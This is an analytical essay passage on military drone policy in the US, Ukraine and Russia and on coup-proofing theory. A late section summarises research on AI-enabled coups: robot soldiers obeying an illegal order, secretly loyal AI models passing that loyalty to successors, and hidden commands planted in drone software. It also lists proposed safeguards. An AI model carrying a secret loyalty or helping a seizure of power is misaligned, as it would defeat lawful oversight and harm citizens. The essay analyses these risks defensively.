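Nearly all of the new money depended on a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority, so a party that controls both chambers can pass them without the other party's votes. Republicans controlled both chambers, but in June Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, two of their senior senators on spending, doubted that the bill could pass.

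Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responded by threatening the services' favourite programmes. He said that if the reconciliation bill failed, the Pentagon would have to decide how many expensive traditional weapons it was "willing to sacrifice" for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

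By November the bill had little chance. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The defence blogger CDR Salamander also pointed out in *So, the Defense Appropriations Bill Just Dropped* (2026) that the Republicans will soon lose control of both chambers.

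The Senate's draft spending bill would give DAWG a small fraction of the money requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an extra $3 billion for the group in the regular budget. It also lists about $4.1 billion for 25 additional F-35 fighters.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, 2025 reconciliation law | $2.5 billion | Congress has provided it |
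| DAWG, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Congress has provided it |
| DAWG, fiscal 2027 request | $54.6 billion | Nearly all depends on the stalled reconciliation bill |
| DAWG, extra money in the Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | $3 billion | Committee draft, November 2026 |

The senators objected to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, because firms will not build factories for orders that may stop after a year. They do not appear hostile to drones themselves. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also says that the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the 2025 law almost a year after Congress passed it. That figure covers all kinds of weapons, but it suggests that DAWG would have struggled to spend 240 times its previous budget in a single year.

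The largest obstacle to the administration's plan was therefore a disagreement among elected civilians. Posen's theory works best when civilians agree on what they want, and American civilians often do not. For more than a decade the Air Force has tried to retire its Global Hawk surveillance drones and spend the money on a more modern drone better suited to jamming, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it.

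### A manager above the services

On 29 June 2026 Hegseth signed a memo creating a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg. The purpose was to move authority from the military services to a powerful new drone office (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*).

The manager has the power over money that Replicator lacked. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), the civilian secretaries of the military departments must follow the manager's directions when they buy or fund the systems covered. The manager can order changes to their budget requests, and Feinberg settles any dispute. The manager also oversees DAWG's work and budget.

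These powers remove some checks along with the delays. The manager oversees operational testing and decides when a drone is ready for mass production, so an official under pressure to deliver large numbers of drones also judges whether they work. The memo also gives the manager a say in the revision of the Pentagon's autonomy policy that Trump had ordered in NSPM-11 earlier that month.

The manager's authority over aircraft covers only the three smallest of the Pentagon's five size groups, which go up to 1,320 pounds. It also excludes the largest existing programmes of every kind. The Air Force's new drone wingmen and the Navy's MQ-25 tanker are far heavier than the limit, so Hegseth took over the drones that least threaten pilots' role and left the services in control of the aircraft that work most closely with their fighters.

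In August the Navy created its own portfolio manager for robotic and autonomous systems. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) presents the post as a partner to the Pentagon's portfolio manager and attributes past delays to the department's own "fragmented" practices. A service might create such a post either to cooperate with the Pentagon or to keep control of its own decisions.

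### Can the services wait it out?

Officers who dislike a civilian leader's project can usually expect to still be serving when that leader leaves. Few deputy secretaries serve much longer than one presidential term, whereas an officer's career can last 30 years. Hicks, for example, left office in January 2025, 17 months after announcing Replicator and seven months before its deadline.

The services still faced Hicks's policy after she left office. Her successors, who came from the opposing party, renamed the programme and tried to expand it enormously. The services can wait out a policy only if the next appointee cares less about it, which was unlikely with large drone wars under way in Ukraine and then the Middle East. This continuity is the episode's best support for Posen, because the outside threat kept two administrations that agreed on little else pushing in the same direction.

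The new arrangements could still lapse in calmer times. A later defense secretary could cancel the drone manager's post with another memo. Officers assigned to the manager still belong to their own services, and the manager can only contribute to their performance reviews. The services still control promotions, which matter most if Rosen is right that innovations take hold through them.

The services will also have to look after the drones. In March, Senator Jack Reed asked how they would take over the management of Drone Dominance. Senator Deb Fischer asked about training at the same hearing, and West said that the services would have to set up training centres and schools, and that one question was whether they were "prepared to absorb and inhale" the drones. Small drones wear out, crash and become obsolete within months, so a stock of 200,000 would soon be of little use if nobody replaced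 it. After the programme's last planned purchases in January 2028, the services could let the force shrink just by spending their money on something else.

Past reforms give little reason for confidence. Steckler cites an Army history which found that attempts to reform weapons buying between 1960 and 2009 had produced "only minor improvements". Central control doesn't guarantee success either. A single office has run the F-35 program for three services since 2001, and the program has still had a decade of delays.

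Civilian leaders have also so far avoided the hardest fight, which is over cutting ships and fighters to pay for drones. Both the 2025 law and the failed $350 billion bill offered extra money for drones, so the Pentagon didn't have to make those cuts. Michael has threatened to sacrifice traditional weapons, which would start that fight if he carried it out. The Senate committee would instead spread its drone money across the services. That could give their officers a stake in the new weapons, but it would also give the services back some of the control over money that let them set Replicator's terms.

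## Do new branches and commands get round the old services?

Political leaders who doubt that the existing services will give drones enough support can put a new organisation in charge of them. Ukraine and Russia have each created a separate branch for uncrewed systems since 2024, and the United States plans a command for them by October 2027.

### Why a separate organisation might help

Air forces often fund drones with money taken from fighters, and many of the generals who make that choice rose by flying fighters. Officers in a drone force have no careers in fighters to protect. They compete for promotion with other drone officers, so some are bound to become generals, which Rosen thought an innovation needs. They also write their own doctrine, and are unlikely to treat drones as support for helicopters, as Army aviators did with the Shadow.

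A separate drone force must still compete for money, but now in the defence ministry and the legislature, where it has its own advocate and faces older and larger rivals. It therefore needs political support to grow, and it may achieve little if civilians lose interest.

### What earlier separations gained and cost

Britain created the first large independent air force, the Royal Air Force (RAF), in April 1918 by merging the flying arms of its army and navy. By 1940 the RAF had linked radar stations, control rooms and fast fighters into a system that held off the German air force. Civilian pressure, as well as independence, contributed to this success. The RAF's leaders had considered bombers more important, but in 1937 a civilian minister, Thomas Inskip, pressed them to give fighters priority.

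In the 1918 merger that created the Royal Air Force, the Royal Navy handed over nearly 3,000 aircraft and more than 50,000 people, including most of the officers who understood flying. The government did not decide to return control of carrier aircraft to the Navy until 1937, and the Navy began the Second World War with a biplane as its main torpedo bomber. The US Navy, which had kept its aviators and given them a route to senior command, had better carrier aircraft by 1941. Losing a generation of naval airmen clearly set the British back, though tight budgets did too.

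A newly separate service can also resist the next new weapon. The US Air Force left the Army in 1947 with bomber officers in charge, and their attachment to bombers probably helped delay the intercontinental missile.

The US Space Force, which Congress created in December 2019, is a closer test of the argument about careers. In 2017 Representative Mike Rogers complained that none of the 37 colonels the Air Force had chosen to become brigadier generals was a career space officer. Heather Wilson, then the Air Force's civilian secretary, opposed a separate service because it would add cost and complexity. The Space Force's budget grew from about $15 billion in 2021 to about $29 billion in 2025, but some of that growth came from programmes it took over from other organisations, and Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons would have pushed spending up anyway. The change in promotions is easier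 to attribute to the creation of a separate service, since the Space Force now promotes its own officers and they no longer compete with pilots to become generals.

### Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in February 2024 to create Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. Many drone teams had started as improvised groups inside ordinary brigades, often with help from volunteers and donors. Zelensky wanted official posts for drone specialists, dedicated units, proper training and a way to collect what crews had learned.

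The branch soon promoted to its command someone who would have had little chance in a peacetime army. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader, volunteered in 2022, built one of the country's best-known drone units, and took command of the branch in June 2025.

In late 2025 Brovdi said that the branch made up about 2 percent of Ukraine's military and inflicted about a third of Russian losses. Two percent would be roughly 18,000 people, based on the 880,000 troops Zelensky had reported that January. If Brovdi's figures are right, members of the branch inflicted on average about 25 times as many losses per person as the rest of the military.

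Brovdi has an obvious interest in a high figure, though his has some basis in evidence. Ukrainian drone units film their strikes, and confirmed hits earn them points that they can exchange for equipment under a government scheme. But mines and artillery shells carry no cameras, so a count based on video probably favours drones. Drone crews also depend on infantry to hold the line in front of them.

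Even an accurate figure would not measure the effect of creating a separate branch, because several of the branch's strongest units began inside ground brigades and were already successful when they transferred. The Achilles unit, for example, came from the 92nd Assault Brigade. Ukrainian officials estimated in 2025 that drones of all kinds caused at least 70 percent of Russian losses. If the branch caused a third of the losses, drone crews elsewhere in the armed forces caused slightly more. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence for the value of drones and of promoting a man like Brovdi, but much weaker evidence that drones need their own branch.

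### Russia's unmanned systems troops

President Vladimir Putin said in June 2025 that Russia was forming its own unmanned systems troops, and a deputy commander announced in November that the branch existed. The branch has recruited university students with contracts that promise work with drones, which may attract people who would never join the infantry.

Russia's branch may already be much larger than Ukraine's. In January 2026 General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, estimated its strength at about 80,000 people and said that Russia planned to double it within the year. That is an enemy's estimate, and it may include crews who still serve with ordinary regiments.

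Russia's best-known drone organisation, the Rubikon centre, is older than the branch. The defence ministry set it up in 2024 to develop tactics, train crews and send its own teams to the front. In early 2025 those teams attacked Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region and hunted Ukrainian drone operators, with considerable success. Rubikon had money, good recruits and the minister's backing without belonging to a separate branch, so those advantages may matter more than formal independence.

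### The planned American command

The two countries' new branches partly inspired a proposal in the US Senate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a new combatant command, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, into its draft defence bill. Combatant commands direct forces in a region or for a particular function, while the services normally recruit, train and equip those forces.

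The committee considered a new service and decided against it after what one official called a "very long, very spirited" debate. A staff member quoted in Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* pointed out that drones, unlike satellites, have no domain of their own because they work on land, at sea and in the air. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* reports that staff also concluded from Replicator that buying drones is not enough, and that somebody has to form trained units and deliver them to commanders. The new command would do this at first and hand the work to the services "sometime in the future".

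The bill only permits the command. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat who supported the idea, called the provision "permissive, not mandatory". The House committee's bill has no matching provision, according to Federal Budget IQ, so the proposal depends on negotiations between the two chambers.

On 30 September, without waiting for them to finish, Hegseth announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. In April he had planned only a smaller command under an existing one. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports a target date of 1 October 2027 and "service-like authorities", which suggests powers to buy equipment and prepare forces that usually belong to the services.

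Special Operations Command already has powers of this kind. Congress ordered its creation in 1986, against the wishes of much of the Pentagon, after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. The command controls its own budget for specialised equipment, but the services still supply and promote most of its people.

Vincent reports that the new command needs a statute. The need is clearest for the service-like powers. Existing law lets the president establish combatant commands, but Special Operations Command's control over its budget and purchasing comes from a law written for it. If Hegseth delegated such powers to the new command, a later secretary could take them back.

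Owen West and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead Project Agincourt, the team Hegseth set up to prepare the command. Hegseth also put them in charge of the drone manager's office he had created in June, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026). The new command therefore starts with an organisation that already has power over the services' drone budgets.

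Their memo of 30 November gave Project Agincourt until 4 December to direct the services on career fields for robotics, until the end of December to consult Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January to send the president a nominee for commander. As of 5 December, nobody had publicly confirmed that the team had met the first deadline.

### Who will promote the robotics officers?

The new career fields may matter more than the command's headquarters. Hegseth said he was introducing them "within each military department", so the services would probably still decide who is promoted. On Rosen's theory, the plan's weakest point is that it gives robotics specialists a recognised job but leaves their promotion to boards run by the older branches.

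Each service will also set up a component command, a headquarters that supplies its forces to the new command, according to Myers and Tucker's *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Army moved first. One day after Hegseth's speech, its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and appoint a senior official to buy autonomous equipment, as Demarest reported in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (2026). Telle also told the Army to plan autonomous forces for at least six of its branches and functions, including aviation and armour, and to open its new drone specialties to every unit that could use them. As with the Navy's new manager for robotic systems, these orders could be cooperation or a way to keep control.

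The draft U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would require the Navy to assess whether to create a single office to control the money for its uncrewed systems, and the Air Force to plan for one official responsible for its smaller drones. Like Hegseth's June memo, both provisions leave out the two heaviest classes of uncrewed aircraft, so the services would remain in charge of those.

| | Ukraine | Russia | United States |
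|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Separate branch, created by decree in 2024 | Separate branch, announced in 2025 | Planned combatant command, with powers that depend on Congress |
| Budget | State funds, plus equipment earned with points | Not public | Promised, but not yet set |
| Career field | Own posts, units and training | Own recruitment and contracts | New fields inside each service |
| Size | About 18,000 in late 2025, from Brovdi's figure | About 80,000 in early 2026, by Ukraine's estimate | None yet |
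| Results | A third of Russian losses, by its commander's account | Hard to separate from Rubikon's earlier success | None yet |

### Would a new command add more waste than speed?

Most published criticism of the American plan is about the Senate's version, which resembles Hegseth's. Common Dreams carries objections from several analysts, many of them at institutes that favour a smaller military. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects the command to duplicate existing work and leadership. The Pentagon had been considering reducing its combatant commands from 11 to eight, and Hegseth himself has called for fewer four-star officers.

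The Senate staff reply that the centralisation would be temporary, which would be more convincing with an end date. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine officer, warns that a command's staff and functions tend to survive even when its headquarters closes. Congress could deal with this by making the command's powers expire unless it voted to renew them. Some duplication may also be worth accepting, since the existing offices fell well short with Replicator.

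### Could it cut drones off from the troops who need them?

Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute argues that central control is a poor fit because many robots will become part of a soldier's personal equipment. David Deptula, the retired general who was so angry about the missed shot at Mullah Omar, fears that a separate command would make drones "less responsive to the commanders who need them most". He now runs the Mitchell Institute, which takes money from weapons contractors and is part of the Air Force's main support association, so he is close to a service that could lose influence. But the Royal Navy's experience under the RAF suggests his concern is reasonable.

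Project Agincourt's leaders promised in an open letter in October to push buying decisions and money down to frontline units rather than control them centrally, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That promise is hard to judge because it was made a year before the command is due to exist. Ukraine offers a more practical example, having created a separate branch while keeping drone crews in its ordinary brigades. The specialist force can run long-range strikes and spread good tactics, while infantry keep the small drones they need within minutes. The main drawback is competition for skilled crews, since a brigade that loses its best drone battalion to the new branch has to build another.

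### A lobby for automation

Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that the command would act as a "sales team for robotics and autonomous systems". Separation is attractive because officers who gain from a weapon will promote it, but they will do so even when a crewed aircraft or an artillery shell would do the job better. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center adds that troops could lose the skills they would need if an enemy disrupted their machines.

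Business interests could strengthen the lobby. On the day he announced the command, Hegseth launched Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. One of its three directors is Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, which makes one of the Air Force's new drone wingmen. Former defence officials told The Intercept that both initiatives invite waste and fraud, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

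Supporters can fairly reply that ships and fighters have had such lobbies for decades, so drones need one to compete on equal terms. That is a good argument about dividing a budget but a weaker one about handing decisions to machines, because no comparable lobby inside the Pentagon gains by keeping people in control. Project Agincourt's leaders also intend to measure success by how fast troops receive a working solution, which gives their staff a reason to see tests and legal reviews as delays.

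A drone force could still come to resist automation. Today's drone units owe some of their prestige to pilots who can steer a small aircraft through a doorway, and software that flies the last kilometre makes that skill less valuable. During a war, crews have a strong reason to accept whatever gets more drones to their targets. In peacetime, a branch led by former drone pilots might defend the pilot's role much as fighter pilots have defended theirs.

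## Do rulers who fear coups resist automation or welcome it?

A separate drone force puts a great deal of firepower under a few commanders. A ruler who took power in a coup worries that they could use the drones against him. That is a more pressing worry than those of the planned American command's critics, who are mostly concerned about waste and lobbying.

### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, and weakening it enough to prevent a coup may leave it unable to protect him. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

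McMahon and Slantchev dispute the dilemma's implication that a ruler is in most danger when a foreign threat makes him build up his army, because a general who seizes power then has to face the enemy himself. Their model compares what a general can expect from loyalty and from a coup, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1 and losing everything is worth 0. Let b be the value of the general's present position, s the chance that a coup succeeds, w the chance that the army defeats the enemy, and c the value lost in attempting a coup. A loyal general can expect w × b. A plotter can expect s × w − c, so a coup is worth attempting only if w × (s − b) is greater than c.

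Suppose b is 0.5, s is 0.7 and c is 0.1. Against a weak enemy that the army would beat nine times in ten, w × (s − b) is 0.18, which is more than c, so the general plots. Against a strong enemy that it would beat only four times in ten, the figure is 0.08, which is less than c, so he stays loyal. On this account, the risk of a coup arises when the ruler misjudges the enemy. If he overestimates the threat, he gives the army more strength than it needs, and a general who knows the enemy is weaker can use that strength against him.

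If McMahon and Slantchev are right, a serious foreign threat should make rulers less afraid of giving their generals powerful machines. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, expects foreign threats to reduce this fear much less. She argues that regimes almost always guard against coups first, even when the foreign threat is grave, because a coup can end a leader's rule in a day, while wars usually leave time to adapt. She expects fear of coups to be strongest in personal and military dictatorships and in countries with a recent history of coups, and much weaker in single-party states with strong institutions, such as China.

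### How rulers coup-proof an army

Rulers in the Middle East had good reason to protect themselves against coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of the attempts succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power there in November 1970 and was still president when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examined how he and the rulers of Iraq and Saudi Arabia had lasted so long.

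All three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of a trusted sect. The supply of such people is limited. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 people to provide 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, roughly the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, so it had enough men to supply bodyguards but too few to fill an army.

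Rulers who need a larger army than they can trust often set up other armed forces to check it, a practice called counterbalancing. Saudi Arabia, for example, recruits its National Guard from tribes loyal to the royal family and has stationed parts of it between the capital and the regular army.

The units that guard a ruler can become a threat themselves. In Syria, Asad's brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, whose four brigades were the largest force in Damascus. Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983 and began to suspect that Rifaat wanted his job. For weeks in early 1984, Rifaat's troops faced other guard units that Asad had moved into the city, until Rifaat backed down. Iraq's Republican Guard grew from one brigade in 1980 to 28 by the end of the decade, far too many to fill with men from Saddam's home town. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam's regime formed a Special Republican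 Guard, partly to protect itself from the ordinary one.

Rulers also divide their security services. In June 1973, Iraq's only security chief nearly overthrew the regime. The regime then created several agencies that watched the army and one another.

Talmadge describes how the same fear affects an army's daily work. An army preparing for war promotes its best officers, trains realistically, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages units to share information. A ruler who fears a coup may instead get rid of officers who win battles, because their troops might follow them against him. He may ban live-fire exercises, especially near the capital, and require headquarters to approve even small movements. He may also stop officers in different units from talking freely to each other, because they could plot against him.

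Scholars disagree about how far rulers deliberately keep their officers unskilled. Quinlivan found that all three regimes he studied gave officers a real military education. He argues that such education can make coups less likely, because a skilled officer knows how many units a coup needs, and each extra unit makes the plot easier to discover. Talmadge thinks skill mainly makes officers more dangerous. McMahon and Slantchev consider it wasteful to hire incompetents, since a ruler can get an equally strong army for less money by choosing good officers and giving them fewer resources. The disagreement matters for automation because armies need skilled people to run complicated machines.

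### What coup-proofing costs in war

The 1973 Arab-Israeli war allows an unusually clean comparison. Shortly before it, the Soviet Union sent several hundred new T-62 tanks to both Egypt and Syria. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that would lead the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave its T-62s to Asad's guards and two reserve divisions, so the divisions that made the first assault had older tanks. Most of Syria's T-62s eventually fought, but in desperate attempts to break through after the surprise had worn off. Quinlivan reports that the guards seem to have lost many of theirs in a single attack on the third day.

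In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge extends the argument to two pairs of warring countries: North and South Vietnam, and Iran and Iraq. She finds that fear of coups led some of these regimes to waste their military strength, and that practices could differ within one country over time or between units. This variation supports her argument because national wealth or culture cannot easily explain why one army fights well in some years and badly in others.

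Iraq changed the most. Late in its war with Iran, its army fought much better than people usually expect of a coup-proofed dictatorship. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the improvement to Saddam, who came to see the threats to his rule differently and changed how the army promoted, trained, commanded and informed its officers. According to Quinlivan, the leadership considered at a crucial meeting in March 1987 that its defensive strategy might lead to defeat, and decided to expand the Republican Guard. The regime then moved many of its competent officers into the Guard.

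Foreign pressure loosened the restrictions, as McMahon and Slantchev would expect, but only after more than six years of war. Most of the benefit went to the force Saddam trusted most.

### Does counterbalancing work?

The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested counterbalancing on a much larger scale in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). She used more than 2,200 sources to compile data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, as she explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). She included rulers who fell, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on rulers who counterbalanced and survived. That focus had made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them.

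De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival forces, but that plotters attempt them just as often. An attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, probably because the regular army resents its rival. De Bruin cannot rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect trouble. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly found that coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer while the general risk of a coup remains high.

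The kind of force also seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the following year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically clear effect. Rival forces can also turn a coup into a civil war. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but another attempt in 1965 escalated into one.

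De Bruin's explanation of why coups fail is especially useful for thinking about machines. Rival forces may make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or some soldiers may fight back because a new ruler might disband their unit. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) examined 16 attempts, 12 of which failed, and concluded that soldiers' willingness to resist was the main reason coups failed.

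An automated guard has no job to lose if the regime falls, so it would resist a coup only if its instructions required it or its controllers chose to fight. A plotter who captured those controllers or got their passwords might meet no resistance.

### Why a fearful ruler might resist automation

Autonomous weapons need engineers who understand the software, officers who know when to trust it, and realistic exercises that reveal its faults. A ruler who follows Talmadge's pattern distrusts these people and restricts these exercises. He may buy the weapons for display without letting anyone learn to use them properly.

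A ruler who fears coups could worry even more about data. Targeting software works best when it combines reports from many units, so the people who run it know where every unit is, possibly including the ruler's guards. That knowledge would be very useful for planning a coup. If he keeps each unit's data separate, the software will miss targets that the combined data would show. Officers who are afraid to report bad news will also feed it false information, which faster analysis cannot correct.

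Automation also carries a risk of subversion. To turn a battalion against the ruler, a plotter has to win over its officers and hope that the soldiers obey. An engineer who hid a command in the software of a thousand drones could turn them all at once. The ruler probably cannot read the code himself, so he has to rely on other engineers to check it, and they might belong to the same plot.

### Why he might welcome it

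Machines could also solve the shortage of trusted people. If one loyal operator could do the work of ten soldiers, Quinlivan's division of 10,000 men would need only 1,000 operators, who could come from a community of about 7,000 rather than a community of 70,000. The ratio is hypothetical, but even a smaller ratio would let a ruler rely less on troops from groups he distrusts.

Machines also appeal to a ruler who fears his own people. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler without staging a coup, by standing aside during an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so their officers may see little reason to fire on crowds to save the old one. A weapon that selects its own targets does not depend on soldiers who might hold fire because they expect to serve the next government or have relatives among the protesters. A remotely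 operated drone gives the ruler much less of this protection, because its operators might hold fire for the same reasons.

Software may suit a ruler who likes to control everything from headquarters, because he can set its limits centrally and receive its reports directly, without relying on officers who might mislead him. Better information about foreign enemies could also ease the guardianship dilemma in McMahon and Slantchev's model, where the danger comes from generals knowing more about the threat than the ruler does.

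A ruler who fears coups may welcome automation in some forces and resist it in others. Syria and Iraq gave new equipment to their guards before the regular army. If rulers treat automation the same way, they will automate surveillance and the protection of the capital early. They will let the regular army have advanced systems only later or under tight restrictions, even though automation would help most there in a foreign war.

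There is very little direct evidence on how fear of coups affects automation. Quinlivan, Talmadge and De Bruin studied armies of human soldiers, and the cases above involve tanks, guard brigades and family quarrels rather than autonomous systems. A proper test would compare which units received autonomous systems first, and who could switch them on, across regimes of similar wealth and technical ability. If the regimes differed in these respects, an analyst could easily mistake a shortage of engineers for a fear of coups.

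### Who holds the controls? An illustration

A ruler's choice may depend on who controls the machines, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose ten commanders lead the army, each has an independent 30 percent chance of joining a plot, and a coup needs at least six of them. The plot then succeeds about 4.7 percent of the time. Now suppose machines replace the ten commands and two people hold the controls, each with the same independent 30 percent chance of joining. If it takes both of them to use the machines, a coup succeeds 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If either can use the machines alone, a coup succeeds unless both stay loyal, which is 51 percent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

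The results change a good deal with the chance that each person joins.

| Chance that each person joins | At least six of ten commanders | Both controllers | Either controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 75% |

When disloyalty is rare, a large group is safest because a plot needs many people to be disloyal at once. Once each person's chance of being disloyal rises above about 0.4, the two joint controllers are safer than the ten commanders.

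A ruler would also choose two controllers more carefully than ten commanders. If he could find two relatives who each had only a 5 percent chance of turning against him, requiring them to act together would cut the risk to 0.25 percent, far below the 4.7 percent for the commanders. But if either could act alone, the risk would be almost 10 percent. Automation therefore appeals most to a ruler who has a few people he trusts and a reliable way to make them act together.

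The result depends heavily on the assumption that people decide independently. Officers watch each other during a coup and tend to join the side that seems to be winning. If everyone did the same thing, with a 0.3 chance that they all rebelled, the risk would be 30 percent under all three arrangements. The calculation also ignores the chance that the plot is discovered. Six plotters form 15 pairs who might give themselves away in conversation, while two plotters form only one. A controller who can act alone does not have to talk to anyone, so even an excellent secret police might learn of the plot too late.

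Requiring both controllers to operate the machines makes it harder to turn them against the ruler, but it also lets one disloyal controller stop them from defending him. If each controller independently has a 30 percent chance of being willing to do this, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one is. With the machines blocked, ordinary troops could carry out the coup.

The list of controllers may also be incomplete. If an engineer had a secret way to command the machines and the same 30 percent chance of plotting, the risk when any controller can act alone would rise from 51 to 66 percent.

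### Takeovers from above

A ruler may be the target of a coup, but he could also use loyal machines to seize more power than the law allows. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and any of them can refuse. Established democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI could replace most soldiers, a leader would no longer have to persuade them. The leader would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

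The leader might not even have to plan it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. The head of state is legally the commander-in-chief and insists that the robots obey him. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

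Forethought also considers machines with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones until some reached the armed forces. A small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could also take over machines that were loyal to the state. Or a leader could use AI to design and build a new force in secret, without the many workers who would normally notice.

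Hendrycks worried that competition would lead states to lose control of their machines. Forethought argues that competition is dangerous even if a leader keeps perfect control, because the leader could use the race with a rival to get loyal machines approved quickly.

### Could safeguards prevent this?

Forethought proposes several rules for military AI:

- No single person should control enough machines to stage a coup. Orders should pass through several officials, or need approval from several, possibly with a judge able to veto them.
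- Developers should train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties.
- Armed forces should use AI from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised company cannot subvert everything.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, with access to the models' inner workings and training data.

The first rule takes the same approach as the illustration, where requiring both controllers reduced the risk from 51 to 9 percent. It also has the same weakness, because anyone whose approval is necessary can block a lawful defence. Talmadge's work suggests that the rule could also weaken an army in war. Armies fight better when field commanders can act quickly under a clear chain of command, and sending orders through several officials resembles what dictators who fear coups do to their armies. A democracy could limit the damage by requiring extra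 approvals only when machines operate on its own territory. That would cover most coups, but someone would have to protect the software that determines whether a machine is inside the border.

Training machines to refuse illegal orders is difficult. During a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim to be acting legally. Forethought acknowledges that it is not obvious what an AI system should do then, and that commanders may not trust a weapon that can refuse their orders. An enemy might also learn to trigger a refusal by making a lawful attack look illegal.

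Although a leader who wants to seize power could remove the safeguards, Forethought argues that even imperfect ones could prevent most attempts, because many leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity arose. It also argues that some safeguards are hard to remove, because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service alone. This second argument looks weaker since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and President Trump's June 2026 order against letting suppliers disable military AI. There are good military reasons for the order, but it also removes one of the outside checks that Forethought relied on.

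The argument also depends on how much force machines can use without people. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot, so a leader who wanted to use such drones against a parliament would have to persuade many crews. Even after taking the capital, a coup fails unless the rest of the state soon accepts the new rulers, and officials can refuse to work or provinces can refuse to obey. Forethought expects AI to replace those people too, but this requires automation far beyond the armed forces. If a country automated its army first, its civil servants would still provide some protection against a coup, but a country that had automated both would depend almost entirely on whoever controlled the systems.

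## Do democracies and autocracies brake differently?

A dictator who fears his own generals has a reason to hesitate over military automation. Most elected leaders lack that reason, but they face other obstacles. A legislature can withhold money, a court can hear a complaint, a newspaper can expose a failure, and a supplier can refuse to sell, as Anthropic did. On that comparison, democracies seem to have more brakes.

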